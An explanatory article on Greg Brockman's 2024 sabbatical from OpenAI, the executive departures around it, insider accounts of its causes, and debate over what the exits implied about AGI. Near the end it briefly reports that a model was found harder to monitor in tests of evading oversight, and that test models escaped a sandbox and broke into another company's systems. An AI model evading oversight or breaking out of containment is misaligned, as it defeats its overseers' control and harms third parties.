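# Greg Brockman's 2024 leave from OpenAI and November return

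## What happened between August and November 2024

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of its eleven co-founders, announced in early August 2024 that he was taking leave until the end of the year, which he called a sabbatical. He was back at work on 12 November, about seven weeks early. His leave probably drew so much attention because several other senior people left OpenAI for good in the same months, while the company was raising a very large sum from investors and planning a new legal structure.

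Brockman had been at OpenAI since its founding as a non-profit research organisation in December 2015. The founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) named him chief technology officer, the post he had previously held at the payments company Stripe, with Ilya Sutskever as research director and Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Altman later became chief executive and Brockman president. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

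### The board crisis of November 2023

Reporters in 2024 nearly always introduced Brockman as Altman's ally, a label that goes back to five days in November 2023. On 17 November, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The board also removed Brockman as its chairman but expected him to stay in his job and report to the new chief executive. Instead he told staff "based on today's news, i quit" and posted the message on X, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

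According to *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024), the board appointed two interim chief executives, first Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and then Emmett Shear, before Altman returned five days after his firing. Brockman came back too, again as president. Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, lost his board seat but remained at the company. A new three-member board took over, without Brockman.

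Altman had described Brockman's role a year earlier, in a message to staff on his own return to OpenAI, which the company published. He wrote, "Greg and I are partners in running this company," and admitted that the two had never worked out how to show this on the organisation chart.

### Two exits in May

Sutskever left on 14 May 2024, twelve weeks before Brockman's leave began. OpenAI (2024) announced his departure that day with a message from Altman, who wrote that Sutskever had "something personally meaningful" to work on. In a warm farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati, according to Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder and Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever is leaving the company*. He then founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

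Jan Leike left with Sutskever. The two had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Leike's first post, on the same Tuesday, amounted to "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). By Friday he had given his reasons, which were much harsher than Sutskever's. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his disagreement with the leadership over the company's core priorities had reached a breaking point. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, add that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and folded its work into other research. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI leaders had founded in 2021.

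Sutskever left OpenAI before Brockman's leave, while Brockman was still one of the people running the company, but some later coverage makes this order unclear. Business Insider's *Greg Brockman, a key Sam Altman ally, returns to OpenAI* (2024) dates Sutskever's exit to June. The Decoder's November article, *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three-month break*, lists it among the departures of "recent months", alongside people who left while Brockman was away.

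### The posts of 5 and 6 August

John Schulman, another co-founder, announced on X that he was leaving for Anthropic. Brockman's post followed a few hours later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024). Schulman had led the group that trained OpenAI's models to follow human instructions, a large part of what made ChatGPT usable, and had taken charge of alignment research after Leike left.

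Brockman wrote in a three-sentence post that he was taking a sabbatical "through end of year", his "first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI 9 years ago". He added that the mission was far from complete and that "we still have a safe AGI to build". OpenAI confirmed that he was taking time to "relax and recharge", according to The Catalyst's *OpenAI co-founder Schulman leaves for Anthropic, Brockman takes extended leave*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. The post did not suggest that he was resigning, and Maginative's *OpenAI sees leadership shake-up as co-founder exits and president takes leave* (2024) described him from the start as planning to return.

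Accounts differ by a day on when Brockman posted about his leave. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI co-founders step back as Schulman leaves for rival Anthropic* puts it on Monday night, 5 August. The copy of the post in Windows Central's *Sam Altman might be one of the last original founders* (2024) is dated 6 August, although the same article dates Schulman's departure announcement to Monday. Time zones probably explain the difference, since late Monday evening in San Francisco is already Tuesday on the American east coast and in Europe.

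In a note to colleagues that he made public, Schulman said he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work. He expected to find new perspectives at Anthropic among people engaged with the same topics. "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," he wrote, adding that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it and that his decision was personal. People tend to be polite when they leave a job, so the note doesn't establish what Schulman thought in private. Still, Leike, a senior alignment researcher, had publicly criticised OpenAI when he left three months earlier, whereas Schulman made a point of praising its support for alignment research. Schulman did not stay long at Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported the following February that he was joining a startup founded by Murati, who had also left OpenAI.

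The third person named in that week's headlines was Peter Deng, a vice-president of product who had joined OpenAI in 2023 after leading products at Meta, Uber and Airtable. Deng had already left before that week, "in recent months" according to a spokesperson and "some time ago" according to TechCrunch. The Information, which broke the story of the leave, still grouped him with Brockman and Schulman as a "trio". None of these reports gives a reason for his exit.

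The Information judged that the three moves "appear to be unrelated to one another", although its reporters also took them as a sign that OpenAI's leadership had yet to stabilise after Altman's firing and rehiring. The known facts fit the view that the moves were unrelated reasonably well, and the connection between them was mostly the timing of the news. One man was going to a competitor and had stated a research interest, another had already left, and the third said he was coming back.

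### Three founders or two

Some reports that week said three of OpenAI's founders remained, while others said two. Both counts were correct. The usual total of eleven comes from OpenAI's 2015 announcement, which named Altman and Musk as co-chairs and listed nine others: Brockman, Sutskever, Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Andrej Karpathy, Pamela Vagata, Durk Kingma, Vicki Cheung and Trevor Blackwell. After Schulman left, Altman, Brockman and Zaremba remained.

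During Brockman's leave, reports put the number of founders still at OpenAI at three or two, depending on whether they counted him. Clark's *The AI Founder Exodus* counted three "still employed", while the South China Morning Post counted two because Brockman and Schulman were both absent. Meyer and Goldman also counted two, including only founders "still working full-time". Fortune published their article on the morning of 26 September and, about an hour later, Hetzner's *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (2024), which counted three and noted that one of them was on sabbatical. Three is the better figure for most purposes, since Brockman never left the company, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Co-Founder Returns to Startup After Monthslong Leave* (2024) used it after he returned.

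The lower count does partly reflect how OpenAI felt to people who had known it earlier. A former employee who left before the board crisis told Meyer and Goldman that OpenAI was a different company without Sutskever, and that "with no Greg, it's a very different company".

### September and October

Brockman had been away for fifty days when three more leaders announced their exits. Murati told Altman on the morning of Wednesday 25 September that she was leaving, and announced it publicly a few hours later. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, followed the same day.

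Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces all of their notes. Murati, after six and a half years, wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration". McGrew, after eight, wrote that it was "time for me to take a break" and that there was no better capstone to his work than the release of o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model. He said he would stay two months to help with the handover. Zoph called his departure a personal decision at "a natural point for me to explore new opportunities". None of them complained about safety or the leadership. Murati and Zoph both thanked Brockman by name alongside Altman.

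Altman wrote to staff that the three had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably", although their exits on the same day looked like a walkout. He said that, given the timing of Murati's decision, it made sense to announce everything together and have a single handover. He conceded that the abruptness was not natural and passed on Murati's reasons for it: there is never a good time, anything slower would have leaked, and she wanted to go while the company was doing well. Altman had an interest in making the day look orderly, but the notes from the three who left are consistent with his account. If they announced together for logistical reasons, as he said, the shared timing is poor evidence that they acted in concert.

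In the same message, Altman reorganized the company's leadership. Mark Chen became senior vice-president of research, working with Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May. Altman listed six people who would report to him and wrote that he would now spend most of his time on the technical and product side, after a year or so spent mainly on everything else. He named no successor to Murati as chief technology officer. He also did not mention Brockman, but that may mean very little because Brockman was on leave.

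All this happened during a fundraising round. According to reports in September, OpenAI was seeking about $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, along with a restructuring that would free its for-profit arm from the control of the non-profit board. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Hetzner quotes, called the valuation "absolutely insane" with so many leading people gone, and urged investors to ask what was going on. On 2 October, OpenAI announced in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) that it had raised $6.6 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $157 billion, which includes the new cash. Without that cash, the valuation was about $150 billion, as reported before Murati resigned. Thrive Capital led the round, with Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank among the backers, according to a source who spoke to O'Brien (2024) for *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*.

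Another senior employee, Lilian Weng, announced her departure in the week before Brockman returned. She was vice-president of research and safety and had been at OpenAI for seven years.

### The return on 12 November

On 12 November, Brockman wrote on X, "longest vacation of my life complete. back to building @OpenAI." He had been away for 98 days, counting from 6 August, and returned 49 days before his announced leave was due to end on 31 December. He did not explain his early return in the post.

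He had also sent a memo to staff that day, which Bloomberg first reported, citing a person familiar with the matter. Brockman told colleagues that he had been working with Altman on a new role for himself that would let him focus on significant technical challenges. Other outlets, including The Decoder, quoted "significant technical challenges" as Brockman's own words, but the phrase is part of a paraphrase in Bloomberg's report, so the memo's exact wording is uncertain. OpenAI confirmed his return but did not publicly confirm anything about the role, so heise online's *Greg Brockman returns to the helm of OpenAI* described his future position as still unclear.

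That left reporters to guess his title, and their guesses differed. CNBC's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three months of leave* reported that he was returning "as president". Business Insider called him "formerly OpenAI's president" and wrote that he was taking on a new role. Bloomberg and Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns to ChatGPT maker* (2024) both described a leave "from his role as president", which is consistent with either account.

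CNBC's account fits the rest of the record better. Business Insider gave no source for "formerly", and its reporter may have inferred it from the talk of a new role. During the leave, the Associated Press still called Brockman OpenAI's president in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024). An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) gave him the same title in the spring of 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Neither report rules out a gap, but no outlet reported that he had given up the title. He could also have kept it and still needed a new role, because how he and Altman divided the work had never been very clear from the title "president".

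## Why Brockman took leave, according to insiders, OpenAI and Brockman

Insiders who spoke to reporters about the leave also described an unclear division of work between Altman and Brockman. In August 2024, the public explanation was that Brockman wanted a rest. Eight weeks later, Fortune cited unnamed people who knew the company as saying that his way of working had caused friction with staff and that he had not gone on leave entirely by choice. OpenAI responded that the leave was entirely his choice.

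### What insiders told reporters in 2024

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) give the more critical account in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, published by Fortune on 1 October. Their sources said Brockman had no specific portfolio and moved between projects as he liked, sometimes joining late without an invitation. They said he also expected staff to keep up with his own "brutal pace" and messaged some of them in the middle of the night. This angered people on teams that reported to Murati, and she often had to restrain Brockman or soothe those he had upset.

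One source said Brockman was eventually "voluntold" (slang for being told to volunteer) to take a sabbatical. Kahn and colleagues also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had met with Brockman and told him to take time off.

The complaints about Brockman are better supported than the claim that he was ordered to leave. Fortune attributes its description of his habits to several sources, and anyone on the affected teams could see a late change to a project or a message at three in the morning. Only Altman, Brockman and the people they confided in could know what the two men said to each other. Fortune had a single source for "voluntold" and does not explain how that person knew. Its account of the meeting with Altman is a one-sentence summary of another newspaper's reporting, so the word "told" is weak evidence that Altman gave an order. He could also have offered advice or settled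 the matter jointly with Brockman, and a short summary can easily blur the difference.

The sources' motives are hard to judge. They were current and former employees and other people familiar with OpenAI's operations, and they asked for anonymity because they feared breaching nondisclosure clauses. They took some risk by talking, but readers cannot tell whether any of them had a grudge against Brockman or how close they were to the events. The article was mainly about Murati's resignation the week before, and it presents Brockman largely as a problem she had to deal with. Someone who worked closely with him might have described the same events differently.

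Brockman was not the only cause of strain at the company. One source told Fortune that OpenAI gave its safety teams nine days to assess GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, and that they worked 20 hours or more a day to meet the deadline. OpenAI denied that it had rushed and said it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process". Zaremba, the third remaining founder, wrote publicly that during the work that led to o1 he had "a fierce conflict" with Zoph over compute, the chips and processing time that AI models need. Some of the anger about Brockman's pace may have been about how fast OpenAI worked in general.

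The company had also grown from fewer than 800 employees to nearly 1,800 in the ten months after the board crisis. Many of the new staff came from large technology companies, where people usually expect to know who is in charge of a project. A founder who joins whatever project interests him is probably easier to accommodate in a small research laboratory than in a company that size.

### Complaints from 2023

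People had complained about Brockman well before 2024. The Wall Street Journal and *The Optimist* (2025), a book about Altman by Journal reporter Keach Hagey, report that Sutskever gave OpenAI's board a document accusing Brockman of bullying. They also report that Murati complained she could not do her job properly because Brockman was so close to Altman, and that many employees had already asked Altman to rein Brockman in.

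The New Yorker later described a larger set of papers, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* summarizes. According to that summary, Sutskever compiled roughly 70 pages of memos about Altman and Brockman in autumn 2023, drawing on Slack messages and human-resources documents. Sutskever was well placed to know, as a co-founder, chief scientist and director who had worked with both men since 2015. He was also one of the directors who later removed Altman, and if he wrote the memos to persuade the rest of the board, he had a strong reason to choose the most damaging material. His allegation of bullying is more serious than anything Fortune's sources described, but it remains an allegation. The law firm that later investigated the crisis for a new board found a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, but the conclusions that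 Fortune reports do not cover Brockman's conduct.

The 2023 complaints show that Fortune's sources did not invent the friction afterwards to explain the leave. But if employees had been asking Altman to act since 2023, the insiders' account does not explain why he waited until August 2024, and Fortune names no event that changed his mind. The complaints may have slowly accumulated. A simpler possibility is that Brockman was ready for a break by then and Altman encouraged him to take it.

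Hagey reports that Murati's complaint was partly about Altman. She ran the technical teams, but Brockman could go over her head to Altman, who regarded him as a partner. During the board crisis, Murati became interim chief executive and Brockman was to report to her, but he resigned instead. After Altman and Brockman returned, the arrangement she had objected to was largely back in place.

### OpenAI's reply

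An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the decision to take a sabbatical was entirely Brockman's, and repeated that he would return at the end of the year. OpenAI was in a better position to know than most of Fortune's sources, since its spokesperson could have asked both men.

OpenAI also had a strong interest in denying that it had pushed Brockman into taking leave. Fortune's article appeared the day before OpenAI announced its new funding, and investors would not have liked reading that the chief executive had sent the president away. Even without a funding round, few companies would tell a reporter that they had pushed out a co-founder on leave. OpenAI would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence about what happened.

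The spokesperson added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the article's characterisations, while accepting that turning a research lab into a global company "requires growth and adaptation". Fortune reports no specific reply to the claims about uninvited interventions and messages at night. This doesn't mean OpenAI conceded them, since companies often decline to discuss how a named person treats colleagues, and reporters rarely print everything a spokesperson tells them.

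### What Brockman has said

Brockman's posts in August and November 2024 were about rest, and neither mentioned complaints or a conversation with Altman.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published on 4 September 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson raised the board crisis, noted that Brockman "took a sabbatical not too long after", and asked whether the two were linked. Brockman talked about the crisis but did not mention the leave. He said that 2023 had revealed "interpersonal tensions that had built up" and that "we had not sufficiently gotten ahead of" them. He concluded that OpenAI had to manage relations between people and have the hard conversations early. He then offered to go into more detail, but Thompson's next question was about ChatGPT. Brockman passed up an easy chance to say that the leave was unrelated to the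 crisis, though it would be unfair to call this a refusal to answer.

Later in the interview, he said that "a couple of years ago" OpenAI had "a lot of management debt", meaning management work it had put off, and had needed to mature. Counting back from September 2026, that is roughly when he was on leave. He was describing the whole company and did not say that any of the debt was his. Still, he agreed, as OpenAI's president, that the company was badly organised around the time when, according to Fortune's sources, he had no defined job.

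Brockman was more open about his working habits. Thompson reminded him of a blog post he had written as Stripe's new chief technology officer, in which he worried about losing touch with the product and resolved to write code again. Brockman said he had kept that up "probably for almost another decade", which would put the change in the early 2020s, since he became chief technology officer in 2013. He said that he had since learned to help a team without writing the code himself, and that letting go had been difficult.

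Brockman also looked back happily on a 24-hour sprint at Stripe, when the team went without sleep to finish an integration with the credit card networks that was supposed to take nine months. He recalled that when ChatGPT's sudden popularity overloaded OpenAI's systems in late 2022, people "swarmed" to put faster code into production, including some he had written.

These stories fit the insiders' description of him quite closely. Colleagues may be grateful for a senior engineer who drops everything and works through the night in an emergency, but they may feel differently when he does this, without being asked, to a project they are about to finish. Brockman's memories therefore make the reported habits more believable, but they don't show whether Altman told him to take leave.

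### The Musk trial

Press coverage of the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit does not appear to include any sworn statement about why Brockman took leave, although several of the people involved testified under oath. Brockman and Sutskever were among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and the court heard recorded testimony from Murati.

Brockman's testimony largely concerned older history. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that lawyers questioned him about his personal journal entries and OpenAI's original non-profit mission. He told the court that Musk did not understand AI and had belittled a researcher so badly that the person nearly left the field. The criticism of management that week was aimed at other people. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) describes witnesses attacking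 Musk's temper and technical competence, and former board members questioning Altman's honesty.

The court transcripts could contain an exchange about the leave that no reporter thought worth mentioning, but that would be a little surprising. Musk accused the defendants of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission, and Brockman's reasons for taking three months off had little bearing on that.

### Whose decision it was

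Most of these accounts can be true together. Brockman's very long hours over nine years could have exhausted both him and his colleagues, and he could have wanted a holiday that many of them also wanted him to take. The insiders' version is also consistent with his plan to come back, which he announced on the first day of his leave.

The accounts conflict only on whether the decision was "entirely" Brockman's, as OpenAI said. If Altman told him to take time off, it was not, even if Brockman was free to refuse and glad to accept. Either OpenAI overstated Brockman's independence, or Fortune's source and Fortune's summary of the Journal overstated the pressure on him.

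The two accounts would nearly agree if Altman raised the complaints and suggested a long break, and Brockman accepted. An employee who heard about that conversation could reasonably say Brockman was "voluntold", and a spokesperson could say fairly honestly that the choice was his. Altman had reasons to suggest a break rather than impose one, since Brockman had quit within hours of Altman's firing in November 2023 and Altman had publicly called him a partner. No source has described the conversation this way, but this version requires the fewest people to have said something plainly false.

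The way the leave ended is weak evidence of why Brockman took it. He came back seven weeks early, which counts against the idea that Altman had imposed a fixed leave. The new role that Bloomberg and Reuters reported would be an obvious remedy for the problem Fortune's sources described, a powerful executive with no portfolio. But OpenAI had lost its chief technology officer and chief research officer during his leave, so it would be normal to discuss a new role with any returning executive.

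### The disputed link to Murati's exit

Kahn and colleagues also connected Brockman's conduct to Murati's resignation on 25 September, listing complaints about his leadership style among the pressures that "seem to have taken a toll" on her. The word "seem" suggests that this was the reporters' inference, and they quote nobody who had heard it from Murati.

Murati's spokesperson denied that burnout or management problems had played any part in her decision to leave. Murati had worked closely with her teams, the spokesperson said, and thought that a run of "big wins" made this a good moment to leave. The spokesperson also said that managing staff conflicts is a typical part of a senior executive's job, which comes close to accepting that there were conflicts. Murati knew her own reasons better than anonymous colleagues did, but people leaving a company on good terms seldom blame someone who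 still works there.

The timing is weak evidence against Fortune's inference. Murati resigned seven weeks into Brockman's leave, when she was no longer dealing with him every day. If he had been her main difficulty, August and September should have been easier than the months before. But he was due back at the end of the year, and she may not have wanted to deal with him daily again.

Fortune reported that Murati had many other difficulties. Her safety teams pleaded for more time before the GPT-4o launch, and she told them the date could not move, although she had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them. Many of the teams under her thought o1 was not ready for release in September, and the company overruled them. Some of Altman's supporters had also distrusted her since the board crisis, when she told a staff meeting that the board had informed her of Altman's firing 12 hours before announcing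 it. They thought she should have warned him. Given these difficulties, nobody outside the company could say how much Brockman affected her decision, and quite possibly he did not affect it at all.

Her sworn testimony suggests that she had a larger grievance with Altman than with Brockman. She said in the recording that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times been deceptive with her. The lawyers had far more reason to ask her about Altman than about Brockman, which may partly explain the emphasis.

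## What outsiders inferred about OpenAI and AGI

In August 2024, people outside OpenAI had Brockman's short post, Schulman's note and a growing list of departures to go on, much less than reporters later learned by interviewing staff. Some suspected that Brockman would not come back. Others argued that OpenAI could not be close to AGI, because senior people would not leave just before it arrived.

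### Doubts about his return

The technology writer M.G. Siegler, an early doubter, acknowledged in *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil* that Brockman had promised to come back. But he noted that "everyone kept saying" much the same about Sutskever after the board crisis, and Sutskever had then left to start his own company. Siegler counted only two founders still working at OpenAI and said of Brockman, "we'll see".

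With so many founders gone, some doubt about Brockman's return was reasonable. The comparison with Sutskever was weaker, because he and Brockman had taken opposite sides when the board removed Altman. Brockman had also given an end date himself, whereas Siegler was recalling what other people had said about Sutskever. heise's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman goes on sabbatical* took the opposite view from Siegler's, treating Brockman's remark about the work still to do on AGI as a further sign that he would return.

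*Will Greg Brockman return to OpenAI following his leave of absence?*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, drew 20 forecasters, who at one point put the chance of his return at 52%. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023), opened the day after Altman's firing and also covered the two men joining a competitor before 2025. It resolved "no", with the forecast at 0.1%, but it was about both men, so it provides little evidence about whether Brockman might leave alone.

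During the leave, The Information reported that senior leaders at OpenAI had come to expect Brockman back within about a month, and that his break "had sparked speculation that he might not return". Doubters then questioned how long he would stay once he was back. Palazzolo wrote in *Can Greg Brockman Find a Future Back at OpenAI?* that his return would test how well he could coexist with Altman and others.

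*Greg Brockman returning to OpenAI. How long will he last?* was a play-money prediction market on Manifold. Its creator was sceptical that he would stay long, partly because OpenAI seemed to "function just fine" without him and partly because all the co-founders except Altman had supposedly left, though Zaremba was still there. In the weeks after Brockman's return, traders put a 9% chance on his announcing his departure before 6 January 2025, 18% on his taking another leave or a smaller role by the same date, and 29% on his joining an existing competitor by June. None of these things happened, and in September 2026 he was still OpenAI's president.

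Those who doubted Brockman would return were wrong, although few of them had made firm predictions. A forecast of 52% is close to even odds, and Siegler had said only that he would wait and see. The doubters seem to have given too little weight to Brockman's own announcement, which proved a better guide than the other founders' record.

### The argument from departures to AGI

The argument about AGI appeared within days of Brockman's post. Tangermann, in *Why Are OpenAI's Most Prominent Employees Leaving?*, an article for Futurism, quoted two people who made it on X. Benjamin De Kraker, an AI developer, asked why prominent people "keep leaving" if OpenAI was "right on the verge of AGI". Gary Marcus wrote that the three departures "would be inconceivable if AGI or even just major profitability were close". Neither man set out his reasoning in full, but it seems to run like this:

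1. OpenAI's senior staff know how close the company is to AGI.
2. People who knew that AGI was close would stay.
3. Senior staff are leaving.
4. So AGI is not close.

Senior staff knew things that outsiders did not. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022. OpenAI released it in March 2023, so for about half a year staff could use a model far better than anything the public had seen. If OpenAI had built something like AGI by August 2024, Schulman and Brockman would very probably have known.

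But it is much harder to know what will come after the models a lab already has. Brockman said in the same interview that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised him, and called this "my prediction error". He also said that two years earlier, around the time of his leave, people at OpenAI would have thought that models needed to take in very long texts at once. Letting models write notes to themselves turned out to work surprisingly well instead. People who were wrong about how models would improve could easily have been wrong about how soon AGI would arrive.

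The claim that people who knew AGI was close would stay is the weakest part of the argument. Some would stay for the money or to take part in a historic event, but others might leave because they were frightened of what OpenAI was about to build or how it was building it. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, said in July 2024 that he had resigned because he "didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". Tangermann asked whether people were leaving because they had lost confidence in AGI or because they were afraid of it, and acknowledged that Brockman might simply need a rest.

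Saunders was one of many to leave. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported on 26 August a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the exit of another safety-minded employee, repeats the estimate as "more than half". Even the lower figure is a problem for De Kraker and Marcus's argument, because safety researchers were among the people most likely to take a nearby AGI seriously, and they left in large numbers. Their departures don't show that AGI was close, since someone can object to a company's attitude to safety however far away AGI is.

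People could also leave OpenAI and keep working towards AGI. Schulman, Leike, Sutskever and Murati all joined or founded other AI companies, and Siegler noticed in August that several of the original team were now pursuing OpenAI's original goal elsewhere. Their moves suggest that they did not think OpenAI was about to reach AGI alone. This conclusion is more modest and more plausible than Marcus's. AGI could still have been quite near if several companies had a chance of building it.

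Marcus also overstated how many people had left. Of his three "dramatic" departures, Brockman's was a leave with an end date and Deng's had happened earlier, so only Schulman's was new and permanent. The claim became stronger in September, when Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned. But Altman, Zaremba and Pachocki stayed, and they knew as much as most of the people who left. Anyone who treats resignations as evidence that AGI is far off should also treat decisions to stay as evidence that it is near, but neither De Kraker nor Marcus mentioned the people who stayed.

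An example with invented numbers shows how little the departures should have changed anyone's mind. Suppose someone in July 2024 thought there was a one-in-five chance that AGI was close, and that such departures were half as likely if it was close as if it wasn't. The news should have lowered that estimate to about one in nine. If fear of AGI made departures equally likely in both cases, the estimate should not have changed. Marcus's word "inconceivable" implies an estimate of zero, which would require knowing that nobody leaves a company on the verge of AGI.

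### How the argument has fared

Marcus predicted that people would remember August 2024 as the month when "the Generative AI bubble burst", and that investors would lose confidence and valuations would fall. Less than two months later, OpenAI completed its $6.6 billion funding round. After Murati resigned, Marcus pointed out in *OpenAI's slow-motion train wreck* that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 or its video generator Sora, and had lost $5 billion in a year. These facts are better evidence of trouble than resignations because they concern OpenAI's products and finances directly, whereas people resign for all sorts of reasons.

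AI has also advanced very quickly since then, so anyone who took the departures as a sign that OpenAI's research was about to stall was wrong. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its preparedness framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), this means that Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra also helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

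These measures do not establish how close AGI was in August 2024. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Finding security flaws and proving theorems are a small part of that work. Progress after 2024 also depended on discoveries that nobody had made by then, so it is a poor guide to what Schulman or Brockman could have known.

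The answer also depends on what "close" means. If Astra is AGI, it arrived about 25 months after Brockman went on leave. De Kraker's phrase "right on the verge" suggests weeks or months, and by that standard his doubt was justified, though the departures were a bad reason for it. Someone planning a career would probably call 25 months very close. Even then, Brockman's three-month leave would not have been absurd, since it took up only about an eighth of that time.

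### Brockman on AGI and safety

Brockman's own statements are a more direct guide to what he believed, although he made most of them in public as an executive with something to promote. He told Stratechery that he was thinking a lot about AI safety before he co-founded OpenAI, and that he ran a weekly reading group on the subject at Stripe. He described the field then as "more philosophy". He had decided that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best thing he could do with his career. He was recalling this more than ten years later, but it fits what he said before the leave. In Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023), he looked beyond AGI and said it was time to think about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. When he announced his leave, he wrote that there was still a "safe AGI"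 to build.

Brockman next spoke about AGI at length at the SK AI Summit in Seoul on 4 November 2024, eight days before he returned to work. KED Global (2024) had listed him among the speakers four weeks earlier as OpenAI's president. The South Korean conglomerate SK Group, which organised the conference, billed him as "Chairman and President" (SK Group, 2024), although he had lost the chairmanship a year before.

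Lee Jun-pyo, head of the investment firm SBVA, moderated the discussion and asked whether AI would soon surpass human intelligence. "Briefly speaking, considering AGI, yes," Brockman replied, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Greg Brockman, OpenAI Chairman*. He predicted that AI would raise industrial productivity by 10 to 20 times, rather than two or three. He said it would replace some workers but also make it possible to start more companies, and that a universal income could one day let people live better than they do now. He urged the audience to think about what kind of world they wanted to create.

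The newspaper reports no remarks on safety. This is weak evidence that Brockman had lost interest in the subject, because the article is short and the reporter may have left things out. The word "soon" came from Lee's question, and Brockman's reported answer gave no date. The article does show that he was publicly optimistic about AGI near the end of his leave. If he had lost faith in it over the summer, as De Kraker's argument would suggest, his reported remarks did not show it.

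By the spring of 2026, Brockman was more specific. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI had settled the debate over how far text models could go, and that "it is going to go to AGI". When OpenAI launched Astra in September, Fried reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though the words she quotes are more cautious: "I think it might be about this model." He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

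Brockman's confidence came with a looser idea of what AGI is. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term. Brockman had an obvious reason to use it that way on the day of a product launch, but he was just as vague with Stratechery. He said there that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", and that people at OpenAI had once expected a single moment everyone would recognise. By his own account, his view on this has changed, though he did not say when.

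He said in the same interview that people must keep control of AI "forever", as he had long believed, and that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck" to development. He called Astra OpenAI's most aligned model yet and said he could see a way to make such systems easier to monitor. But according to Fried, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in its own tests of whether the model could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

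Brockman's safety statements have shifted mostly from principle to daily operations, and recent events explain this better than his leave does. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. When Thompson pressed him on why OpenAI had not tested its own defences sooner, Brockman said that the company had since changed its culture and operations, and had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. He did not connect any of this with his three months away.

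## Brockman's work during the leave and role after it

Brockman spent part of his leave on engineering work for Evo 2, a biology model trained on DNA. The Arc Institute, a non-profit biomedical research organisation in Palo Alto, trained the model with the chip company Nvidia and several universities. After returning to OpenAI, Brockman took charge of its computing, and in 2026 he also took over its products and much of its daily management.

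### Evo 2 and the cost of long sequences

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it predicts the next nucleotide, one of DNA's four chemical letters. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the researchers trained it on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, 30 times as much data as they used for its predecessor, Evo 1. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In tests on a gene associated with breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones.

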